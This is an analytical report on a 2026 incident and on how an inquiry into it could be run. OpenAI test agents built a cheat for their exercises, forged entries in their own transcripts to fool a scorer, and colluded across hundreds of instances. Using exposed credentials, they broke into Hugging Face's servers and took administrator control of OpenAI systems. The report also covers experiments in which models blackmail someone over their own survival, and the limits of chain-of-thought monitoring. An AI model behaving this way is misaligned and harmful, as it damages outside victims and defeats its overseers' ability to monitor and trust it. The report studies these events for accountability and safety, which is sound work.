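OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 7. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its exercise, concluded that its task was impossible. On July 8 it asked other agents for help through the rebuilt Artifactory. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting messages there. By the end of July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

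*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, a way to work out the flag for any exercise without using the specified flaw. But their instructions warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. After reading the published paper on ExploitGym, the agents also expected an automated scorer to search their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed, but they spent the following days trying to get past it.

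Hundreds of agents divided up the work. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some studied the scorer, and some looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

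The agents turned to Hugging Face because they expected to find records there showing how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent obtained private files from a Hugging Face server, and other agents soon did the same. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack.

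By July 13, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, they had run code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said they had reached five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

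### How OpenAI found out

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the break-in affected its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and stops the ExploitGym tests |
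| July 21 | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |
| July 23–25 | OpenAI locks down the research model's weights and stops all use of the model |
| July 29 | Hugging Face publishes a technical account; the outside researchers start work at OpenAI |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff describe the message board at Black Hat, a security conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |
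| September 30 | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

When the alert came on July 19, nobody at OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face. Agents were still attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. That day they gained administrator control of some of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including access keys. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, or had kept quiet about it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realize what its agents had done.

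OpenAI's first explanation of why its models broke in has not held up well. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that they had done so "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database." Hugging Face gave a similar explanation, and many news stories repeated it. Five weeks later, the outside researchers concluded that most of the agents were more interested in the scorer than in the answers. OpenAI had described its early findings as preliminary, but a first account can be hard to correct, as happened with the false hijacking times in the aviation agency's 2001 chronology.

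### Three investigators, six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

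OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts chosen by its own staff, then about 200 more. The investigators could not tell how much was missing. On their second visit, on August 5 and 6, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back to examine a much fuller set.

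They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts. When they repeated the sampling test on their third visit, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set, though for a few the match was only likely. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that the records covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the message board.

The sampling test may be the most useful thing the investigators did, because it let METR measure how much it was missing, although METR still needed OpenAI's consent to get the rest. The 9/11 Commission's staff, by contrast, discovered the gaps in the Federal Aviation Administration's records only because employees happened to mention what was missing.

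Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Three people could read only a tiny fraction in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and pick out passages for them to check. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. The computing would have cost roughly $400,000, but OpenAI provided it free.

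### What the investigators found

The evidence on motive came from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30 percent.

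The percentages are rough, because the investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. But the general conclusion is convincing, because the agents already knew how to produce the flags and had much less need for an answer key.

Many agents recognized that they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but the agent that had found the exposed credentials vetoed this because it would manipulate a real person. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

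At least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7 percent, contained false entries. Agents had found ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators saw no sign of larger-scale falsification, but they could not rule it out, since a skillful forgery would be hard to detect. The 9/11 Commission's staff could check officials' testimony against recordings from the day, but the comparable records in this case were the transcripts, some of which the agents had altered.

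### What the investigation left out

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. They saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on July 6. The period excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued until July 19.

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. For example, the investigators could not assess the June 27 decision to let the run continue. They did not examine whether the agents' behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behavior. METR had listed all three subjects in an earlier proposal for such investigations.

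OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, to protect its intellectual property. The report's first page states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, and readers have to trust METR on this.

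The investigators also could not run the research model, which had driven most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanations by changing the conditions and watching what the model did.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the transcripts for the investigators, had taken part in the attack. It made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When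 the investigators asked another copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have made the behavior sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the behavior. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics objected to calling the investigation independent when OpenAI had set its dates, agreed on its questions, and supplied its evidence and computing power, and could also delete parts of the report. They pointed out that METR's access to future incidents would depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Some wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

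METR partly acknowledged the problem in a footnote. The investigators knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they wrote that this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

In their favor, the investigators took no payment apart from the free computing, and they described the limits of their work in detail. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, answered their questions and twice invited them back when the evidence proved incomplete. The published findings also embarrassed the company. Greenblatt called the arrangement "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents," meaning cases where an AI system pursues something its developer did not want.

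The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions, but they did not control the inquiry. The 9/11 Commission could threaten a subpoena when the White House restricted its access to intelligence briefings, whereas METR could only describe OpenAI's restrictions or withdraw. METR had called for broader access before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyze their training data. OpenAI allowed neither in this investigation.

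### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's technical report covers much of what the agreement with METR excluded. In it, OpenAI discloses the sightings of the message board in May, the decision on June 27 and the attack on its own systems, and concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." OpenAI would probably have said less if it had been trying only to protect itself.

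OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to help validate its findings. CrowdStrike and the other outside experts worked in support of OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often organize investigations this way after a security incident, and it may let them claim that some of the documents are legally confidential. An inquiry with subpoena power might have to go to court to get those documents.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted in mid-August that the public was still waiting to learn what OpenAI had asked the agents to do and whether it had known they were attacking other companies. The technical report addressed the second question by establishing that OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20. Forlini pointed out that the technical report did not include the exact prompt, and METR's report describes the instructions only in general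 terms.

Forlini also found OpenAI's report much less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. The critical essay *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for containing almost no direct quotation of the models' or OpenAI employees' thinking. The absence of the employees' reasoning is the more serious gap. A reader can learn that the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27, but not what they knew about the message board, whom they consulted or what they thought might go wrong.

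The two reports of August 26 also explain the break-in slightly differently. OpenAI wrote that agents expected Hugging Face to have models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks, while METR emphasized the scorer. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published, but OpenAI had reviewed several drafts of theirs.

Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring of agents' chains of thought. It wrote that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover this claim. Even if it is correct, a monitor can more easily detect an incident that its designers have already studied than one that nobody has seen before.

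### Questions from Congress

Members of the House sent letters about the incident in August. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions, and other senators also sent questions. A legislator's letter has no legal force unless a committee follows it with a subpoena, so a company can largely decide what to answer and how fully. OpenAI answered some of the obvious questions about dates and systems in its technical report, but not under oath.

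The letters could still help a later inquiry because they put specific questions on record, and an evasive answer would give investigators somewhere to start.

### California's lawsuit

California has gone further than Congress. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

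Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that the community shares.

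California alleges in its complaint, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two totals may rest on different definitions of an incident. If they are comparable, then in about two months state investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about.

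California says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The events of May and June partly support this. By June 27, people at OpenAI knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to move around its network, and a month earlier an internal team had seen agents reach the internet. But it is less clear that anyone could have foreseen hundreds of agents joining an attack on another company, and the responders in early July had reason to think they had closed the agents' way out of the network.

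The complaint also covers more than the July incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, including independent ones, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. His reply does not address whether OpenAI told the public about all the incidents it knew of.

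The state wants a court order to end the alleged unlawful practices, along with any profits OpenAI made from them and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, unless the court counts a very large number of violations.

A lawsuit can produce sworn testimony and internal documents, as the litigation over the Deepwater Horizon spill did. But California only has to prove that OpenAI broke the law, not explain why the model behaved as it did. The parties could also settle before much evidence becomes public. The lawsuit gives OpenAI a new reason to be careful about what it tells anyone else. Goldman Sachs had a similar reason when the financial crisis commission wanted its records, because regulators were suing it at the time.

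### What remains unknown

No published inquiry has established why the research model was so ready to break rules. OpenAI points to the model's training for persistence and to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in ways its developers did not intend. Agents that had trained while the first message boards existed may also have learned to look for new ones. These explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test them on the model or its training data.

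The decisions of OpenAI's own staff are almost as unclear. The public does not know what the team that saw the message board in May reported, to whom, or why the information did not reach the people in charge of incident response. The public also does not know who approved restarting the tests on July 7, or what they knew about the earlier activity. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its procedures.

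No outside party has examined the events after July 13. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, although OpenAI had trained the two differently in the later stages. The episode suggests that the problem was not confined to one unusual research model, but the agreement with METR excluded that question, among others.

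In the middle of the attack, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the most important coordinators. The investigators thought some outside process had probably shut them down, but they didn't know what it was, and OpenAI's chronology has no entry for it. If a person stopped them, somebody at OpenAI may have noticed a problem a week before the company says it did. If it was an automatic process, the attack might have gone much further without it.

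## What an AI inquiry would need to establish causes and secure evidence

The questions still open about the July attack require different kinds of evidence. Server logs might show what stopped so many agents at once on July 12. Only the people who approved restarting the tests on July 7 can say what they knew at the time. Finding out why OpenAI's research model was so ready to break rules would require experimenting on the model or examining its training. A commission with the 9/11 Commission's powers could demand the logs and question the staff, but it would have no clear right to run the model.

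### Three levels of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted aviation investigators' methods for sorting the causes of accidents. They look for causes in how the developer built the agent, in the task and tools it had, and in what it overlooked, misunderstood or decided badly. A public inquiry also has to ask who allowed the incident to happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, calls aviation the gold standard because its investigators almost always trace a technical failure back to decisions about matters such as maintenance and training. An inquiry could therefore examine what the agents did, what in their task and training produced that behavior, and which human decisions allowed it.

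Investigators can establish what the agents did from transcripts, messages and server logs, if records kept by different parties agree. Some of the July agents forged entries in their transcripts, so an inquiry should check the transcripts' account of important actions against records the agents had less chance to alter, such as Hugging Face's own logs.

The effects of the task and the training are harder to establish. METR concluded that impossible exercises led agents to look for ways to cheat, but this explains the cheating better than it explains an attack on another company. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why hundreds of them accepted assignments from one another.

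To test such explanations, investigators need the model's weights, copies saved earlier in training, the training data, and the rules the developer used to reward the model. They can compare the copies to see when the behavior appeared. They can also search the training data for similar episodes, or retrain a model without part of the data and see whether the behavior goes away. According to The Decoder, METR recommends retraining experiments for the most thorough investigations and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Retraining a large model is so expensive that investigators would probably have to use a smaller one, and the result might not apply to the large model.

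The developer may not know the cause either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. An inquiry that insisted on a single root cause could easily choose the wrong one.

Evidence about human decisions comes from staff messages, approval records and sworn interviews. The 9/11 Commission's methods are best suited to investigating these decisions. Investigators work out what each person knew and when, what the company's own rules required, and whether a different decision would have prevented the harm.

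That last judgment depends on the results of the experiments. If reruns showed that most agents in the same position would attack an outside company, then a small trial before July 7 would have revealed the danger. If only one agent in ten thousand would start such an attack and the rest would follow its lead, OpenAI's staff had much less chance of foreseeing the attack.

### Running the model again

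A language model generates text one token at a time, normally sampling each at random from a range of likely ones. Two runs from the same starting point can diverge within a few words and end quite differently, so a single rerun is weak evidence.

Suppose an agent in a certain situation attacks an outside company one time in 20. A single rerun will miss the behavior 95 percent of the time, and investigators would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Comparing two conditions takes more runs. If removing the message board cut the rate of attacks from 30 percent to 15 percent, investigators would need about 120 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

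A developer that has kept the exact settings, including the number that seeds the random choices, may be able to replay the original run word for word. That would help confirm that a transcript is genuine, but it would not explain the behavior. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes its seed from the clock. Running it at a different time could change the answer, but the time would be irrelevant to anyone investigating that answer. Investigators would learn more by testing which changes in the situation make the behavior more or less likely.

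Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, asked that question about four models in an invented scenario where a model can blackmail a man over an affair. The models sometimes wrote that their own survival came before other ethical considerations, which reads like an admission of motive. The researchers took 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each model and had the model continue 100 times from each sentence. They then examined the continuations in which that sentence's idea never reappeared.

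Removing the sentences about survival barely changed what the models did. The change measured between about 0.001 and 0.003 on a statistic that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Sentences in which a model planned the blackmail had more effect. The researchers concluded that the talk of survival was probably a rationalization, and that the blackmail came from noticing the leverage and forming a plan. An inquiry that quoted the survival sentences as the motive would have misled its readers.

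The same researchers found that the effect of editing a transcript depends on how the edit is made. When they inserted doubts or ethical objections they had written themselves into a chain of thought, the models' behavior mostly stayed the same. When they sampled the model until it produced a similar thought in its own words, the effect was much larger, and some kinds of thought stopped the blackmail entirely. So if investigators paste a warning into an old transcript and see no change, that does not show that warnings are useless.

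An inquiry into the July attack could start agents from chosen points in the stored transcripts and change one thing at a time. It could give them a solvable exercise, remove the message board, or tell them truthfully that nobody would search their transcripts for cheating. If agents with solvable exercises joined the attack just as readily, the broken exercises would matter less than METR's account suggests.

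Such tests would have limits. The July agents influenced one another, so investigators would sometimes have to rerun a large group and count it as one trial. They would also need an imitation of Hugging Face, since they could not let the model attack the real one, and a model that recognized the imitation might behave differently. Reruns would probably reveal the model's tendencies more reliably than they could recreate that week's events.

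### How far to trust the written reasoning

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the computation that led to the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can fail to match, each of which needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
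| Writing the text helps the model to compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Cut or alter the text, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice or order of words | Reword the text without changing its apparent meaning; if performance falls, the exact wording carried something |

In such tests, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Those models are still more faithful than models without such training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning unfolds, as well as on the model. An investigator therefore cannot apply a model's general reliability score to a particular transcript.

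Macar and colleagues also studied how hints influence a model that doesn't mention them. They found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a note such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" pushed a model toward a wrong answer. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that never mentioned the note and gave the same model longer and longer portions of it, without the note. The model gave the wrong answer more often as the portions got longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait," a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30 percent less often. A hidden influence can therefore bias an entire chain of thought without any single sentence that an investigator could identify as the source of the bias.

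But a multiple-choice question is a poor comparison for the July attack, because a model can pick (B) without writing anything down, while a plan that takes days is hard to carry out without notes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. The same survey also reports that a model may keep "reasoning" long after it has settled on an answer. The July agents needed their notes, so their chains of thought are probably better evidence than the hint experiments suggest.

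Newer models may rely less on such notes. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that readable reasoning might depend on the training methods developers used at the time. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models," as Davies and Bearman report. Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though still legible.

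OpenAI's findings of a decline come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Even so, an inquiry into an incident involving a model like Astra would have more reason to test the model's written reasoning before relying on it.

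Investigators may also struggle to understand an agent's recorded reasoning. When OpenAI reported in the autumn that agents had disabled monitoring, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside some of the original reasoning, presumably because readers could not have followed it. An inquiry would need its own interpreters, because a developer that translates the evidence can also make it sound less serious.

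Despite these problems, chains of thought provide evidence that investigators of human disasters usually lack. The 9/11 Commission's staff had to ask officials what they had been thinking nearly two years earlier, and could not question the detainees who knew most about the plot. The July agents wrote down their reasons as they acted. One wrote, "Our fake could be detailed enough," while planning a false record of its work.

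METR noticed that the agents tried to alter the record of their commands but did not seem to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. It suggested that they may have learned in training that they did not need to hide their reasoning from scorers, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the reasoning is more credible because the agents were not writing it for an audience. It could become less credible if developers start penalizing what models write in their reasoning, or if later models learn from accounts of this incident that investigators read it.

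An investigator can treat a motive stated in a chain of thought as a strong lead, then check whether it fits the agent's actions and whether removing it changes those actions. METR could do only the first check because OpenAI had shut down the main model.

### Who holds the evidence

The developer holds nearly all the evidence. Even customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface receive only a summary of the model's reasoning, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), so they have no copy of the raw text to give an investigator.

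| Evidence | Who holds it | How it can disappear or mislead | What would secure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, including chains of thought | The developer | Routine deletion, system resets, agents that forge entries | A preservation duty, then a subpoena for the unedited originals |
| Weights, including earlier versions | The developer | Deletion of old versions; loss of the software, settings or encryption keys needed to run them | A preservation duty covering all of these, and supervised access |
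| Training data, reward rules and change logs | The developer | Unrecorded changes to shared data; deletion for privacy or copyright reasons | A preservation duty, a subpoena and a right to search the data |
| Monitoring and server logs | The developer, its cloud providers and the victims | Short storage periods, repairs that replace the damaged system, agents with administrator access | A preservation order to each holder, with copies kept outside the developer's network |
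| Staff messages, approvals and notes | The developer and its employees | Automatic deletion, private devices, claims of legal confidentiality | A preservation duty, subpoenas and sworn interviews |

Several of these problems occurred in July. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the action times in the time available, so METR estimated them and checked its estimates against exact times for 20 actions. Resets of the agents' computing environments also erased recent activity from many transcripts.

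OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator control of systems there. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. The earlier message board disappeared from the live system when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, so an inquiry would want to check whether its messages survive in the storage OpenAI preserved.

Much of the evidence about agents that customers use may exist only briefly. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers arrange for no storage. The researchers suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period if somebody needs to investigate, and store logs for longer when agents do riskier work. They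 do not propose abolishing the existing policies, which protect people's privacy.

### What Congress would have to add to the 9/11 law

*Public Law 107-306* let the 9/11 Commission demand testimony and "books, records, correspondence, memoranda, papers, and documents." Staff messages and transcripts fit that list. Model weights arguably do too, because they are stored files, but they are of little use without the right software and enough specialized chips to run them. The law did not order anyone to preserve evidence, and it gave the commission no power to inspect or test anything.

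**A preservation duty** would be the most urgent addition, and it has to start before the commission exists. Congress could put it in a permanent law that takes effect when a developer learns of a serious incident. Otherwise, Congress could quickly pass a short joint resolution on preservation alone and argue about the commission later. It gave the Warren Commission subpoena power within two weeks of President Johnson's order. The law or resolution should list the kinds of evidence it covers and require the developer to keep anything that might be covered, so that nobody can decide the order does not apply, as the manager with the air traffic controllers' tape did.

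Congress would also have to decide who keeps the evidence after the inquiry ends. The 9/11 Commission's powers expired a month after its final report, and any duty to preserve evidence that depended on those powers would have expired too.

**Supervised access to the model** would be equivalent to the plant inspections that Congress authorized after Three Mile Island. Investigators would choose the tests and watch them run, while the weights stayed in a secure facility. Ezell and colleagues suggest working on the developer's premises or through a specially built connection with technical support. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a government agency extensive freedom to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and some access to its internal workings. Ortega cautioned that tools for examining a model's internals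 could not yet reliably explain a particular output, so internal access would supplement reruns rather than replace them.

To test a model that attacked another company, investigators could run it on isolated machines, with imitations of outside services, and stop each test at a fixed point. These precautions would reduce the danger of restarting it, to which a developer could reasonably object. Destroying the model would be safer still, but investigators could then never test why it behaved as it did.

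**Independent computing and analysis** would require money and a rule about gifts. The 9/11 law let the commission accept donated services, so an AI commission with the same wording could take free computing from the company it was investigating. METR accepted free computing from OpenAI while investigating it, and the computing it used would have cost about 13 percent of the 9/11 Commission's original budget. METR also depended on OpenAI in less obvious ways. Safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol hindered METR's analysis of the attack until OpenAI let METR work without them, and OpenAI eventually raised by a factor of ten the limit on how fast METR could process text.

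The inquiry should not rely on the developer's model to analyze the evidence, especially if that model was involved in the incident. A rival company's model would be independent of the developer, but using it could expose the developer's secrets to a competitor. Running an openly available model on the inquiry's own computers would avoid that problem, though the model might be less capable. The safest approach may be to use two unrelated models to analyze the same transcripts and have people check a random sample, including passages that neither model flagged.

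**Technical staff without ties to the developer** would be hard to hire on the 9/11 Commission's terms. The commission's law capped consultants' pay at the daily rate of a senior federal official, well below what leading AI companies pay. Congress could raise the cap and bar from the staff anyone who is currently paid by the developer or owns its shares. It should also make outside evaluators disclose whether they depend on the developer for access to its models. Barring everyone who has ever worked for an AI company would probably exclude too many qualified people.

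**Rules on secrets** should distinguish information whose release would hurt the company from information whose release would hurt the public. Details of a training method may be valuable to competitors, while a description of an unrepaired software flaw could help someone attack a hospital. Both are reasons to withhold details, but not to give the company the final word. The 9/11 law required the commission to follow existing rules on handling information but provided no way to settle disputes about business secrets. In an AI inquiry, the developer could propose deletions, the commission could decide, and a judge could hear an appeal under a short deadline. A sealed annex could preserve the full findings for officials who need them.

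Finally, Congress would need **rules for lawsuits** that run alongside the inquiry, as California's suit against OpenAI would. Federal law offers a useful model by barring anyone from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The NTSB interprets this as covering its conclusions about the cause but not its investigators' factual reports. Engineers can therefore help find the cause with less fear that the board's conclusions will decide a damages case, and victims can still use the facts in court.

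Copying that rule probably would not protect against California's suit, because California is not asking for damages. Congress could extend the rule to state enforcement actions, but California would have good reason to object. A narrower option would protect what individual employees tell the commission, except when they lie, and leave the company's own records available to the courts. Congress should also set a deadline for prosecutors who want the commission to postpone an interview, which the Deepwater Horizon subpoena bill failed to do.

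### What reporting laws already require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents." *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three states define the term identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

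In July 2026, the two lawyers thought the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. Nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that some had forged entries in their transcripts, which makes deception easier to argue, although the forgeries were meant to fool an automated scorer. The risk requirement is still a serious obstacle. A developer also has to decide whether an event meets these conditions before anyone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce the information needed for that decision.

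A mandatory report need contain little more than the date and a brief summary. The state would learn that something had happened, but investigators would not get any transcripts. Some of the state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn from companies' assessments of models used internally, even though the model behind most of the July attack was never meant for the public.

The European Union's AI Act requires more documentation. According to Ezell and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models must keep records including the model's architecture, training methods and data, test results and safety measures. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice also called for incident reports to describe the "chain of events" and analyze the root cause, but it didn't explain how to do the analysis or what evidence to use. The EU's AI Office can share information with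 other countries under confidentiality agreements, so an American commission might get some of these documents from it, though the commission would still need the developer to let it run the model.

Ortega proposes that companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. His plan covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the research model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. The Hugging Face case supports this combination, because the company announced the break-in before the developer knew its agents were responsible.

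### The 9/11 timetable applied to July 2026

Congress created the 9/11 Commission 442 days after the attacks, and the commission issued its first subpoena months later. The table applies the same intervals to the Hugging Face attack, counting from July 13, 2026, when Hugging Face shut the agents out.

| Step | 9/11 Commission | Equivalent date for an AI inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| The events end | September 11, 2001 | July 13, 2026 |
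| The law takes effect | November 27, 2002 | September 28, 2027 |
| The first subpoena | October 14, 2003 | August 14, 2028 |
| The original deadline for the report | May 27, 2004 | March 28, 2029 |
| The report comes out | July 22, 2004 | May 23, 2029 |

A log kept for 30 days would have disappeared in August 2026, more than a year before the commission existed. Even a log kept for two years would have expired a month before the first subpoena. OpenAI will probably keep its records of the July attack for longer, because California has sued and companies generally have to keep evidence relevant to a lawsuit. But a settlement could end that obligation, and the next incident might not lead to a lawsuit.

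The weights might survive but be unusable. By August 2028, OpenAI could have replaced the software and chips that ran the research model, and the engineers who knew how to operate it could have left. The 9/11 Commission had a milder version of this problem. People had forgotten things and records had gone missing, but the commission didn't need a working copy of the 2001 air traffic control system to understand what had happened.

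Some findings would also go out of date sooner than others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after the attack, and by 2029 a detailed account of how the July research model reasoned might describe a kind of system that nobody still used. A finding about a training method would remain useful for as long as developers used the method. Findings about human failures would probably remain useful longest, because whatever generation of model companies use, they can set impossible exercises, give thousands of agents a shared storage system, or fail to pass a warning to the right people.

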